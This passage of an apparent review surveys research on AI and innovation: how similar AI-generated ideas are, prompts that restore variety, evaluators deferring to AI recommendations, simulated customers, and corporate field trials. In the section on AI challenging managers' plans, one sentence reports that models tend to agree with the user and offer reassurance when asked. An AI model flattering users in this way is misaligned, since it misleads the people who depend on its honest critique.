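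Both experiments found that people's ideas were more novel, but this result does not always hold. Experts in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, have judged AI-written research ideas to be more novel than those of human researchers. Part of the reason may be a trade-off between novelty and feasibility. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) plots expert ratings of research proposals and finds that the more novel ones tend to be rated less feasible. It also uses AI judges to compare several ways of prompting GPT-5.4 for research ideas, and no prompting method came first on both originality and feasibility. A lead on one of these measures may therefore mean only that one side proposed safer ideas.

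*How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) points out that in the comparison of research ideas, the AI system sampled many candidates and searched the literature, while each person contributed one idea. Such a contest compares two whole processes, including how each selects ideas. That may be the comparison a firm cares about, but it doesn't show whether a person with the same search tools and number of attempts would have done as well.

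### Why AI ideas resemble one another

Girotra and colleagues did not examine how similar GPT-4's ideas were to one another, and they list this as an open question in *Ideas Are Dimes A Dozen*. Terwiesch and colleagues answered it with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The cosine of the angle between two lists measures how similar the texts are. It is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and around 0 when the texts are unrelated. An adjustable book holder and an adjustable laptop stand score high, while either one paired with a strap for water bottles scores low.

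The average similarity between pairs of ideas was 0.22 for the students' ideas and 0.41 to 0.43 for GPT-4's. Terwiesch and colleagues then reanalysed three other experiments and found a difference in the same direction in each. In the circular-economy contest, the average similarity was 0.38 for the crowd's solutions and 0.56 to 0.68 for GPT-4's, depending on which of the six prompting methods was used.

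Embeddings pick up wording as well as meaning. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, give an example about fitness. Two people's suggestions to eat more fruit every day, worded differently, had a similarity score of only 0.37. A model's ideas for a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope, described in nearly the same phrases, scored 0.71. Deng and colleagues therefore sorted each idea by its purpose, the psychological need it meets and the form of the product, and counted how many different combinations a set of ideas covers. People's ideas still covered considerably more combinations than those of a model with no special prompt. Relative to the normal variation between sets of ideas, this gap was about a third as large as the gap under one common embedding measure, but larger than the gap under another. Terwiesch and colleagues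 tested the effect of wording by having a model rewrite every idea in one style, and 80 to 90% of the difference remained. So wording inflates some of the published numbers, but most of the similarity among models' ideas is real.

Deng and colleagues trace the similarity of AI-generated ideas to two causes. A language model is trained to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, so it learns how common things are among everyone who wrote that text. A birdwatcher knows a lot about birds and might suggest a hiking app that follows migration routes. The model's training text also covers birds, but they make up a tiny share of it. Developers then train the model on human ratings of its answers, pooled across many raters, which favours answers that most people find acceptable. Every new chat starts from this same trained model.

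The other cause operates within a chat. Each word the model generates depends on the text before it, so if the first fitness idea is a gadget that tracks progress, the next ones tend to have sensors too. This resembles fixation in people, who are just as prone to it. When Deng and colleagues asked 99 people and 99 separate GPT-4o chats for ten fitness ideas each, every further idea added about one new category, out of a possible three, in both groups. The human group's ideas span more categories overall because different people start from different ideas.

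In the Wharton data, GPT-4's ideas covered a narrower range of subjects than the students' ideas, but their purchase scores were spread about as widely. In the simple selection model, a narrower spread of quality lowers the value of the best idea, so the similarity of GPT-4's ideas need not have made the best one worse. A firm that wants one good product for students loses little if several of its top candidates are versions of the same desk accessory. The similarity matters more for a firm that wants a varied portfolio, or when several firms use the same model.

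### One firm's gain and an industry's loss

The clearest evidence that AI help improves individual work but makes the work as a whole less varied comes from an experiment on writing fiction. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories. They randomly chose some of the writers to have access to three-sentence starting ideas from GPT-4, with one group allowed one idea and another up to five. Six hundred readers then rated the stories without knowing which writers had had help.

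With up to five AI suggestions, writers' stories were rated 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness, meaning roughly whether the story could become a publishable book. Writers who had scored low on a word-association test of creativity improved by about 11% on both measures and caught up with the rest, while the most creative writers gained almost nothing. But the assisted stories were also more alike, by around a tenth of the range of similarity among the unassisted ones. Because writers were randomly assigned the help, it must have caused both effects.

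Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2025) found a similar pattern in *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming*, which reanalysed experiments by Lee and Chung. Participants had come up with gift ideas, toys and new uses for household objects, with or without ChatGPT, and judges had rated the ideas of ChatGPT users as more creative. But when the task was to invent a toy from a brick and a fan, 94% of the ideas from ChatGPT users overlapped with someone else's, according to *New in Nature*, an announcement from the Wharton School's Mack Institute. Penn Today reports that all the ideas from people working alone were unique.

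The 94% depends heavily on the method, which joins two ideas whenever their embeddings are close enough and counts the resulting clusters. In a larger set, each idea has more chances to be joined to another. When Deng and colleagues applied the method to GPT-4o's fitness ideas, the share of unique concepts was 86% in sets of 100 ideas and 48% in a set of 990. The share for people's ideas stayed near 99% at both sizes.

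Doshi and Hauser call the result a social dilemma, because each writer does better by using AI but the group ends up with less variety. Suppose ten stain makers each launch one product, and each product has a 10% chance of being a hit, independently of the others. The chance of at least one hit is 65%. If AI raises each firm's chance to 15% but leads all ten to the same product, the chance that buyers get a hit falls to 15%, and the ten firms have to share the sales. The firms would have to launch at least seven different products to bring the chance of at least one hit above 65%. No experiment has measured this effect across a real industry, where rivals have an incentive to be different that participants in a one-off study lack.

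People can also arrive at similar ideas when they read AI output and then do their own thinking. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, the assisted writers' stories were about 5% closer to the AI's suggestion than the other stories. De Freitas and colleagues connect this to older research on memory, in which examples make related ideas easier to recall and other ideas harder to recall. The effect predates AI and appears in design contests, where average quality rises and originality falls when entrants can see the leading entries. Hiding the entries reverses both changes. Experts are especially vulnerable because their knowledge leads them quickly to familiar solutions.

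As one remedy, Meincke suggests in Knowledge at Wharton that teams start with their own ideas and bring in AI afterwards. De Freitas and colleagues describe another, in which designers see AI-made variants of a successful design instead of the original. The variants keep what makes the design work but change how it looks, so designers have less surface detail to copy.

### Prompts that restore variety

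Deng and colleagues tried a remedy for each of the two causes of sameness in models. They gave each chat a persona so that chats would start in different places. Some personas were well-known fitness entrepreneurs, such as the founder of Lululemon. Others were ordinary characters drawn at random from a public collection, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding. To reduce repetition within a chat, they used a form of chain-of-thought prompting, which tells a model to work in steps. The model first wrote ten short titles, then revised them to be bolder and more different from one another, and then wrote out the ideas.

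The table shows how many different combinations of purpose, need and product form each method covered in up to 990 ideas. The 99 people covered 208 combinations.

| Method | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special prompt | 89 | 63 | 68 |
| Step-by-step revision | 162 | 135 | 144 |
| Entrepreneur personas | 164 | 196 | 172 |
| Ordinary personas | 208 | 215 | 198 |
| Ordinary personas and revision | 264 | 274 | 263 |

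Ordinary personas alone brought the models to about the human level, and adding step-by-step revision took them well past it. Making the model's word choices more random did little, and at the highest setting the output became gibberish. With ordinary personas, each chat stuck more closely to its character's interests and repeated itself more, but the revision step largely made up for this.

Deng and colleagues also gave the revision procedure to people. Eighty-three participants listed ten short ideas, then revised each one to be as different as possible. They covered 184 combinations, compared with 196 for the same number of people who only wrote down ten ideas, and individual lists were no more varied than before. Deng and colleagues compare this to the finding that people told not to think of a white bear think of it more. Low effort might also explain the result, because paid survey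 participants have little reason to rework an answer they have already given.

Terwiesch and colleagues tested a wider set of remedies on student products. They scored each set of ideas as one minus its average similarity, so higher scores mean more varied ideas. The students scored 0.773, a pool of ideas from four companies' models scored 0.763, and GPT-4o with random personas scored 0.757. Asking a model twice to make its ideas bolder lowered the score to 0.575, partly because many of the ideas ended up with added scents. Opening a new GPT-4o chat for each idea gave the lowest score, 0.452, whereas asking for a long list in one chat scored 0.679. In one chat, the model's earlier ideas are part of its input. Many firms probably use these tools in the way that scored worst, with each employee asking their own chatbot for one idea.

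Generating more ideas also helps. As Terwiesch and colleagues increased GPT-4o's output from 100 ideas to 1,000, the typical student idea had a closer and closer match, with no sign of levelling off. The most unusual student ideas remained far from anything the model proposed. Student ideas far from GPT-4's tended to have lower purchase scores, so the ideas the model missed were weaker on average, though an exceptional one could still be among them.

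It is unclear whether these remedies still need people. Terwiesch and colleagues recommend that people find the problems and AI propose the solutions, partly because this combination scored 0.739. But they acknowledge that random personas did slightly better without any human problem-finder. If human ideators contributed only variety, a list of personas could replace much of their contribution. This argument has a gap, because both groups of researchers measured how varied the remedied ideas were but did not have buyers rate them, and a persona with odd interests may produce a product that nobody wants.

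### Newer models and finished projects

The early finding that models with no special prompt produce similar ideas still holds in 2026, and the newest models do worse when ideas from separate chats are compared. Deng and colleagues looked at the first idea from each of ten chats, where ten identical ideas would cover three categories. Ten people covered 14.3 on average, GPT-4o covered 8.7, and GPT-5.6 Sol covered 4.2. They suggest that training for reliability and for following instructions may lead models to favour one answer. Terwiesch and colleagues found uneven improvement between 2023 and early 2025. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, kept returning to desk organisers and came last. The two results are compatible because Terwiesch and colleagues asked for long lists in one chat, while Deng and colleagues compared separate chats.

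Models that are given personas and revise their ideas now produce more varied ideas than people do, contrary to the belief that people's ideas are always more varied. The purchase scores still come from the March 2023 version of GPT-4, because Terwiesch and colleagues tested later models only for variety. There is little reason to expect newer models to do worse on a simple consumer product, but a firm can't tell from the 2023 figures how far ahead of people they are.

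Ratings of an idea may also fail to predict what happens when someone tries it. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers in natural language processing and randomly assigned each a research idea. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had generated the other 24. Participants spent an average of 103 hours carrying out their idea and writing a short paper. Other experts then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

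Before the projects were carried out, reviewers expected the AI ideas to be more effective, scoring them 6.0 out of 10 against 4.8 for the human ideas. Afterwards the AI ideas scored 4.1, while the human ideas still scored 4.8. The AI ideas also fell much further than the human ones on novelty, excitement and overall quality. They ended up slightly behind on every measure. With 43 projects, that final difference could be chance, but the larger fall in the AI scores is solid. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model, but the finding is as much about the judges, experts who still overrated ideas that read well. The Wharton raters may have made the same mistake, since they judged a few sentences about a product nobody had built.

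AI's research ideas have done less well in tests of recent models than in the earlier ratings. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals in four areas of AI, using only literature up to the end of 2025, and compared them with papers that people published in 2026. The proposals often addressed the same problems as the papers but rarely used the same approaches. Overall, they matched the papers' ideas only about 18% as well as the papers matched one another. Variety was a weakness here too. When Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, released in July 2026, chose its own topics, its proposals scored 13 to 19% on a measure of variety, against 84 to 88% for the human papers. With assigned topics and access to earlier proposals, it reached 52 to 63%.

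A proposal that fails to predict what other researchers will do may be original, so Zhong and colleagues had experts compare proposals and papers without knowing which were which. The AI proposals scored lower, with the smallest gap on presentation and the largest on expected success, and those whose ideas matched no human paper did worst. The comparison favoured the human ideas, because people had already carried them out and published them, whereas nobody had weeded out the weak AI proposals. Several of the six models, including Flash-Lite and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, are also their makers' smaller, cheaper versions. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) reports an even harsher result, in which one computer science professor judged none of 30 model-written abstracts novel. But 25 of them came from cases the researchers had picked because an AI judge had got them wrong, and the models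 had written the abstracts from a short prompt without searching the literature.

### From better ideas to fewer people

For a simple consumer product, a language model can write a list of ideas that buyers like at least as much as a student's list, at almost no cost. In the circular-economy contest, it also did much of what a crowd of outsiders did, which suggests that the first people to lose work to it may be contestants and freelancers whom a firm never employed. But the experiments tested only the task of generating ideas, and the researchers did not observe any firm changing its staff. In every experiment, people chose the market, wrote the prompts and arranged the judging, and the researchers did not count those hours.

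Whether a firm then needs fewer people depends on what work the extra ideas create. In Si and colleagues' study, each idea took about a hundred hours to try, and reviewers' scores beforehand were mostly a weak guide to the scores afterwards. Testing is then the bottleneck, so a firm with more ideas may want more people to test them, but only as long as people do the testing. Zhong and colleagues note that AI systems can already carry out much of a research project in AI itself, from the idea through the experiments to the paper, whereas a new deck stain still has to be tested outdoors over a winter.

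## Experiments on judging ideas and processing information

A firm that can produce many ideas quickly still has to choose among them, and people have gained less from AI when making decisions than when creating things. The broadest evidence comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 106 experiments that appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments compared people alone, an AI system alone and the two together.

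People working with AI outperformed people working without it by about 0.64 standard deviations, but did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The shortfall came from tasks in which people had to decide something, such as whether a hotel review was fake. When they had to create something, the combination did slightly better than either alone, although only about a tenth of the results came from such tasks and the gain could be due to chance. Combining the two helped when the people were better at the task than the AI, but when the AI was better, adding a person gave worse results than the AI alone.

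Comparing people who use AI with people who don't shows whether AI assists a worker. To decide whether it still needs the worker for that task, a firm would compare people who use AI with AI alone, and on decision tasks AI alone often did better.

*When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on people's skills, points out that the systems in these experiments were mostly predictive rather than generative, and that people used them within single laboratory sessions. The meta-analysis is therefore better evidence about how people handle machine advice than about what current models can do. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues cover more recent experiments with generative AI and suspect that some of the gains on simple tasks come from "passive pasting", in which workers hand in the AI's output unchanged. Such gains look like assistance in the data, although the worker contributed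 almost nothing.

### When it pays to overrule the AI

In a yes-or-no decision, an evaluator can improve on an AI recommendation only by overruling it when it is wrong. Suppose AI is right about 80 of 100 proposals and the evaluator overrules it on 20. If the evaluator picks those 20 at random, on average 16 overrides will reverse correct recommendations and 4 will fix wrong ones, so the number of correct decisions will fall from 80 to 68. To break even, 10 of the 20 overrides must fix wrong recommendations. Since AI is right four times as often as it is wrong, this means the evaluator must be four times as likely to overrule a wrong recommendation as a correct one.

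The general ratio is a/(1−a), where a is the AI's accuracy. At 95% accuracy it is 19. A more accurate AI therefore makes a human check harder to justify, even if the evaluator is just as skilled as before.

The calculation changes when some mistakes cost more than others. A firm that tests a poor idea loses the price of the test, but a firm that rejects a good one may lose a product. If a wrong rejection costs four times as much as a wrong acceptance, and 80% of the AI's rejections are right, overriding its rejections at random breaks even on average. An evaluator who can spot wrong rejections better than chance should then question the AI's rejections often.

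### Recommendations with and without reasons

In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested how people use AI recommendations in a real contest. Their 228 evaluators screened 48 entries to a 2024 global health challenge run by MIT Solve, which seeks solutions to social problems. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, 72 of the evaluators were experts and 156 were community screeners without special expertise. One group worked without AI, another saw a GPT-4 recommendation to pass or reject each entry, and a third saw the recommendation with a written reason. The evaluators made 3,002 decisions in total, about 13 each.

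Evaluators without AI made the same decision as GPT-4 54% of the time, close to the 50% expected from two coin tosses. Agreement rose to roughly 75% when evaluators saw GPT-4's recommendation, with or without reasons. On balance, the recommendation therefore reversed nearly half of the decisions on which evaluators would otherwise have differed from GPT-4. These rates come from a consultancy's account of the study, Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*.

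The researchers measured the quality of these decisions against the verdicts of four human experts. In the 2025 paper, both groups with AI did better than the group without it, and the written reasons brought no further improvement. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports that in a 2026 version of the study, recommendations alone improved decisions but recommendations with reasons did not. Reasons added no benefit in either version, so that result is firmer than the claim that they cancel the benefit of the recommendation.

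Reasons did change which mistakes people made. Evaluators who saw them were especially likely to go along with a rejection, so they turned down more entries that the experts would have passed. De Freitas and colleagues report that the effect was strongest for borderline entries, where a second look is most useful. These evaluators also engaged less with the entries, because the written reason gave them a justification they could adopt instead of building their own. Rejecting an idea also feels safe, because it commits nobody to spending money.

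The reason an AI gives for its recommendation is a poor substitute for checking, because a language model produces that reason in the same way as any other text. It can be fluent and consistent across criteria without showing how the model reached its recommendation. Lane and colleagues found that persuasiveness and consistency drew evaluators towards the AI's verdict. Reviewers of AI-written code face a similar problem.

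When judges check less, the firm loses much of the benefit of a second opinion. If two judges' scores each have a correlation of 0.5 with the true quality of ideas, and their errors are unrelated, the average of their scores has a correlation of 0.63. If one judge relies on the other, so that their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average reaches only 0.52. In the earlier example of a firm that picks one idea out of 100, a single judge chooses an idea worth 1.00 on average, two independent judges choose one worth 1.27, and two judges with correlated errors choose one worth 1.04.

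People may also become too confident. *Stronger AI Can Make Human-AI Collab Worse* (Nour ITS, 2026) describes MIT research in which decisions could get worse because people mistook repeated evidence for an independent second opinion. For example, an evaluator reads a proposal and gives it a 75% chance of success, or odds of three to one, and a model that reads the same proposal also gives 75%. If the evaluator treats the two estimates as independent, they multiply the odds to get nine to one and become 90% sure, even though nobody has learned anything new about the proposal.

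De Freitas and colleagues recommend that firms not show evaluators the AI's written reasons when screening ideas. Lane and colleagues suggest testing alternatives, such as giving reasons for and against an idea and explicitly inviting evaluators to disagree. Recording their own verdict before seeing the AI's would also protect evaluators' independence, but it would save them less time.

The order in which evaluators consider an idea's qualities also matters. De Freitas and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Grumbach, Lane and von Krogh, who found that judging feasibility before novelty led to choices that were better on average but less varied. Judging novelty first led to more varied choices that were worse on average, which may suit a firm that can test many long shots. Innovation Growth Lab's *Zooming in or panning out* describes a pilot that compares showing AI recommendations on both qualities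 at once with showing the same recommendations in stages.

The Lane experiment has two main limits. First, GPT-4 is an old model, and deferring to a more accurate one would do less damage. Second, the benchmark was the opinion of four experts. Nobody yet knows which of the 48 entries will improve health, so a "wrong" rejection is one that the panel would not have made.

### Models that score business plans

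Several researchers have compared a model's own judgments with those of experts. *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim, 2024) used two sets of start-up proposals. The first was 309 applications from 2021 and 2022 to a European accelerator, which gives young companies money and advice. The researchers drew ten at random, half of them successful, and had GPT-3.5 write its own version of each plan. Investors showed at least as much interest in the AI's plans as in the entrepreneurs'. The second set came from a start-up competition at a business school. A language model evaluated these plans, and its evaluations correlated positively with those of venture capitalists and angel investors, who put their own money into young companies.

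Doshi, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions*, asked several AI models to compare business models, 60 generated by AI and 60 entered by people in a competition. They varied the prompt and the role the AI was to play. Single evaluations were often inconsistent and biased, but when the researchers combined many of them, the resulting rankings tended to resemble those of human experts.

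Pooling AI scores works because part of their error changes with every run, model or prompt, and averages out. Suppose the true quality of proposals has a variance of 1. Each AI score adds random error with a variance of 7, plus error with a variance of 3 that all the scores share, such as a preference for well-written plans. A single score then has a correlation of 0.30 with true quality, and an average of ten scores has a correlation of 0.46. The correlation cannot exceed 0.50 however many scores are averaged, because averaging does not reduce the shared error. Scores from different companies' models help more than repeated scores from one model if the models have different weaknesses.

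Agreement with experts is also an imperfect measure of good judgment, because experts make mistakes too. If an expert's scores and a model's scores each have a correlation of 0.5 with true quality and their errors are unrelated, their correlation with each other is only 0.25. A firm might then conclude that the model is a poor judge, even though it is as good as the expert and useful as a second opinion. A high correlation might reflect shared tastes rather than good judgment. Only outcomes such as sales or survival can show whether the model judges well, and firms rarely have them for ideas they rejected.

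In *Large Language Models Augment or Substitute Human Experts in Idea Screening*, Yang, Borah and colleagues studied a setting closer to a working firm's, a platform that collects advertising and product ideas for corporate sponsors. The platform's own experts screen the entries before the sponsor chooses finalists. De Freitas and colleagues report the results, which cover 153 contests and more than 74,000 entries. Finding all of the sponsors' finalists required reviewing 28.4% fewer entries with a prediction model that combined language-model and expert ratings than with a ranking by average expert score.

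Most of that saving came from a fairly old statistical idea, which is to give the experts' ratings different weights so that they better predict what sponsors want. The language model contributed the smaller part, and the process still relied mainly on the experts' judgment. The platform needs fewer hours of reviewing per contest, but whether it needs fewer reviewers depends on how many more contests it can run.

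AI could also challenge managers' plans. Csaszar and colleagues gave GPT-4 a business school's plan for spending a billion-dollar gift and received 15 objections, among them that a curriculum built around current technology would soon be outdated. Skilled staff would normally need days to prepare such a critique, and junior staff may hesitate to criticise a chief executive's plan for fear of harming their careers, a concern that doesn't apply to a model. However, De Freitas and colleagues mention that models tend to agree with the user, so a manager who asks for reassurance will probably get it.

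The value of an AI judge to a single firm is also uncertain, because its rivals can use the same one. Csaszar and colleagues consider several outcomes. Firms may still gain an advantage from resources their rivals lack, they may gain only a series of short-lived leads, or they may have no advantage at all. People who know something about the firm's customers that is not available to any model would be most valuable in the first case.

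### Finding things out

Much of the work around innovation is gathering and digesting information. Using AI for this work is probably riskier when people are learning something new than when they already know the material, though people often assume it is the safest work to give to AI.

People can check an answer only against something they know. An analyst at the stain firm who asks AI to shorten her own report will notice if it has dropped the main finding. If she asks how a new class of dyes reacts to sunlight, she will struggle to tell a wrong answer from a right one, and reading the chemistry literature to check would use up the time AI saved her.

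People with access to AI also seem to lose track of how little they know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments for *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”*, in which 3,132 participants answered difficult questions and could always decline to respond. The researchers chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. Participants with access to AI almost never declined, whether they had asked for the advice or it appeared automatically. They answered correctly about a third as often as people without AI, and were nearly twice as confident.

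Since the advice was always wrong, the fall in accuracy can't be generalized to an AI that is usually right. The drop in "I don't know" answers is the more general finding, because people cannot tell in advance which answers are wrong. Rewards for accuracy and penalties for mistakes made participants seek and follow the advice less, but they still declined to answer far less often than people without AI. Admitting a gap in knowledge helps a product team decide what to test next.

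Some people gain more from AI than others. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) describes an experiment in which university students studied unfamiliar technical material on their own, with or without AI. AI helped on average, but the gains were very uneven. The study attributes this mainly to differences in how students question the model, verify its answers and direct their own learning. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues likewise find larger gains among workers who judge their own abilities accurately. How hard a task seems is a poor guide to whether AI will help or harm the work. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, an experiment with 758 knowledge workers from the Boston Consulting Group, AI improved work on some tasks and worsened it on others that seemed equally hard.

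Workers who save time on reading do not automatically spend it on checking. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) cites a large field experiment in which knowledge workers saved time but their mix of tasks did not detectably change. A firm that wants more checking probably has to assign it to someone.

AI can also help people use knowledge they have never put into words. De Freitas and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Burnap, Hauser and Timoshenko in which experienced car-design managers looked at machine-generated designs. The images led them to name dimensions they had previously noticed only implicitly, such as the slope of the hood. This use depends on experience, because someone who hasn't spent years looking at cars has little unspoken knowledge for the images to bring out.

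### Simulated customers

Firms also use language models in place of surveying buyers. A common method copies conjoint analysis, in which people choose between versions of a product and researchers use the choices to estimate how much people value each feature. The stain firm might ask a model thousands of times which of two tins it would buy, varying the price, the drying time and sometimes the age or income of the imagined buyer. Surveying real buyers takes longer and costs far more.

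Some evidence suggests that generative AI could simulate people's judgements. Csaszar and colleagues cite Argyle and co-authors (2023), who gave a model the demographic make-up of a region, asked the simulated residents to vote and obtained accurate election forecasts. De Freitas and colleagues summarise tests by Brand, Israeli and Ngwe (2026) that compared simulated buyers with human ones. For existing products and features, the simulated buyers' willingness to pay was often of the right order of magnitude. For a small addition to a familiar product, such as a laptop with a built-in projector, the estimates improved after the researchers trained the model further on older surveys of the same product category, but this training did not improve estimates for other categories.

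The averages do not show that the model's answers vary less than those of real customers. A firm needs to know how its customers differ if it wants to sell a cheap stain to landlords and an expensive one to boat owners. The model's answers cluster around the typical buyer, and the differences between its simulated demographic groups do not match the real ones. Further training on surveys broken down by group made the simulated groups more alike. Every simulated buyer comes from one body of text, and a language model gives similar ideas in separate chats for much the same reason.

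Prices cause a different kind of error. In a normal experiment, researchers vary the price at random without telling participants, so any change in sales must come from the price. Gui and Toubia (2023) did the same with GPT-4, and demand barely fell, or even rose, as prices went up. In ordinary text, high prices tend to appear alongside better brands and more upmarket shops, so a higher price in the prompt changes the whole simulated situation, for example by turning a $60 tin of stain into a luxury product.

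Gui and Toubia made their simulations of shoppers more accurate by telling the model that an experiment was varying the price, and over what range. This worked across several generations of models. Describing the situation in full, including the price of the competing tin, worked less well. Every simulated shopper then bought below the competitor's price and none bought above it, whereas real shoppers on a routine trip often don't look at the other price.

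A more ambitious approach builds a "digital twin" of a particular person from their earlier answers. In 2025, Toubia and co-authors published data for building such twins, covering more than 2,000 people and over 500 questions. The simulated consumers that did not show the sunk-cost fallacy were twins of this kind, and they chose the textbook-rational option far more often than the people they copied. This difference matters most for a new product, because people often stick with what they own for reasons that a rational buyer would dismiss. A model of how a product spreads from buyer to buyer would reproduce these errors and probably enlarge them.

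De Freitas and colleagues therefore see simulation as a preliminary filter and favour combining it with human surveys. In the simplest version, a firm surveys a small number of people, has a model predict the same people's answers, and measures the average gap. It then uses the gap to correct a much larger set of simulated answers. Suppose the simulated buyers would pay $34 on average for the new stain. The firm also surveys 100 people, who say they would pay $30.10 on average, while the model predicts $33.50 for the same people. The model's prediction is $3.40 too high, so the corrected estimate is $30.60.

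The gain in precision depends on how well the model predicts individuals. If willingness to pay has a standard deviation of $10, a survey of 100 people without the model has a typical error of $1. Suppose the firm adds 10,000 simulated buyers whose answers vary as much as real ones. If predictions and real answers have a correlation of 0.8, the corrected estimate has a typical error of about $0.64, as good as a survey of about 240 people. If the correlation is 0.3, the error rises to about $1.19, and the firm would do better to ignore the model or give its answers less weight. A simulation that gets the average right but captures differences between people poorly therefore saves fewer interviews than it seems to.

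Wang, Zhang and Zhang (2026) found that a method built on this kind of correction could reduce error and survey costs in conjoint studies, while treating simulated answers as human ones could make the bias worse. Brynjolfsson and co-authors (2026) found that simulated answers came closer to real ones when the model also received people's responses to other questions, but accuracy varied between goods and demographic groups. The stain firm would need fewer survey participants, but it would still need some whenever it entered a new category, along with a researcher who knows which groups to check.

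## Trials with professionals inside companies

The experiments on ideas and judgement mostly involved students, contest entrants or paid survey participants. Trials inside companies instead give employees problems like those they handle at work, with their own firm's rewards at stake. Three such trials bear closely on innovation, one at the consumer-goods maker Procter & Gamble and two at Boston Consulting Group. In all three, AI helped the employee who used it on most tasks. A colleague would otherwise have given much of that help, so the same data can also be evidence of replacement.

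### Pairs and individuals at Procter & Gamble

New product ideas at Procter & Gamble usually start in very small teams that combine research and development (R&D) staff with commercial staff. Executives there said that the two departments struggled to find time to meet and had different cultures, which could lower the quality of the ideas. Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2026), in *The Cybernetic Teammate*, tested whether AI could help. Between May and July 2024 they ran one-day online workshops in which 791 professionals worked on real needs of their own business units, such as baby care or grooming. (Dell'Acqua and colleagues' 2025 working paper gives the number as 776, which is how many completed every survey.)

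The researchers randomly assigned 154 people to work alone without AI, 155 to work alone with it, 115 pairs to work without it and 126 pairs to work with it. Each pair had one R&D and one commercial employee, who usually didn't know each other and talked over Microsoft Teams. The AI groups had an hour of training and a chat tool that ran on GPT-4, or GPT-4o in the July session. Everyone wrote down five ideas, chose one and developed it into a full proposal, knowing that the best proposals would go to the heads of their business units. Experts who didn't know who had used AI then scored the 550 proposals from 1 to 10, with an average of more than three scores per proposal.

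The table shows average quality in standard deviations, relative to people who worked alone without AI.

| | Without AI | With AI | Gain from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 0 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Pair | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| Gain from a partner | 0.24 | 0.02 | |

The rows show that AI assisted people, since both individuals and pairs did better with it. The columns show that it also replaced a partner's contribution, which was 0.24 without AI and almost nothing with it. These gains are modest on the experts' scale. Compared with people working alone without AI, pairs without AI scored about 6% higher, and individuals and pairs with AI both scored about 10% higher.

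The higher scores with AI are unlikely to come only from proposals looking more thorough. Individuals with AI wrote almost 900 words, against about 380 for those without it, but among people without AI, longer proposals did not score higher. AI also raised the quality of the five short ideas that people wrote before developing one. The experts may still have liked AI's fluent style. Proposals written with AI scored higher on novelty, impact and business potential, but not on feasibility. The feasibility result matters because reviewers in the study of AI-generated research ideas expected more from those ideas than they delivered when someone carried them out.

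### How much of the gain stands in for a colleague

AI helped individuals by 0.37 but pairs by only 0.15. If it had given only help that a partner does not, such as tidying up the text, it would have helped both equally. Dell'Acqua and colleagues therefore suggest that 0.15 of the 0.37, or about 40%, is help that pairs also benefit from. They attribute the remaining 0.22, or about 60%, to AI doing part of what a human partner does, such as contributing the other department's point of view. A partner's contribution shrinks by the same 0.22 once AI is available, from 0.24 to 0.02.

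They call this split indicative because individuals and pairs use AI differently. Two people may discuss an answer that one person would accept, so the 0.15 may not measure the same kind of help as part of the 0.37.

A more serious problem is that the gap of 0.15 between pairs with and without AI is not statistically significant. If AI made no difference to pairs, a gap at least that large would still appear about a quarter of the time. Working back from that probability, the data are compatible with an effect on pairs anywhere between about −0.10 and 0.39. That range includes both zero, at which the whole solo gain would be a substitute for a colleague, and 0.37, at which none of it would be. The estimate of 40% hardly changes when the researchers adjust for business unit, experience and earlier use of AI, but every version uses the same 550 proposals, so any chance error in that sample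 affects them all.

Pairs might also have gained less from AI because they had less room to improve. If there is a limit to how good a one-day proposal can be, pairs would benefit less even if AI did nothing that a partner does. However, pairs with AI produced the most top-quality proposals, which is some evidence against such a limit.

### One joint proposal or two separate ones

About 6% of people working alone without AI produced a proposal that ranked in the top tenth of all entries, compared with about 8% of people working alone with AI, 9.5% of pairs without AI and 15% of pairs with AI. *The Cybernetic Teammate* presents this as evidence that AI and teamwork together are especially good at producing exceptional ideas. The advantage of pairs with AI over people working alone without AI is statistically clear. Their advantage over people working alone with AI is borderline, and their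 advantage over pairs without AI could easily be chance.

A pair also uses twice as many people. If two employees each work alone with AI, and their chances of success are independent, the chance that at least one of them reaches the top tenth is 1 − 0.923², or 14.8%. That is about the same as the 15% for a pair with AI. The two employees also produce two proposals with an average quality of 0.37, while the pair produces one at 0.39. For the same number of people, the experiment therefore gives little reason to prefer pairs, provided that somebody can tell which of the two proposals is better.

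Given this result, a firm can keep its staff and double the number of proposals, which creates more work for the people who develop and test them. Or it can keep the number of proposals the same, assign one person to each instead of two, and still get better proposals than its pairs wrote before. The experiment doesn't show which option a firm will choose. Procter & Gamble cared most about getting a few exceptional ideas, according to Dell'Acqua and colleagues, so it is more likely to choose the first option.

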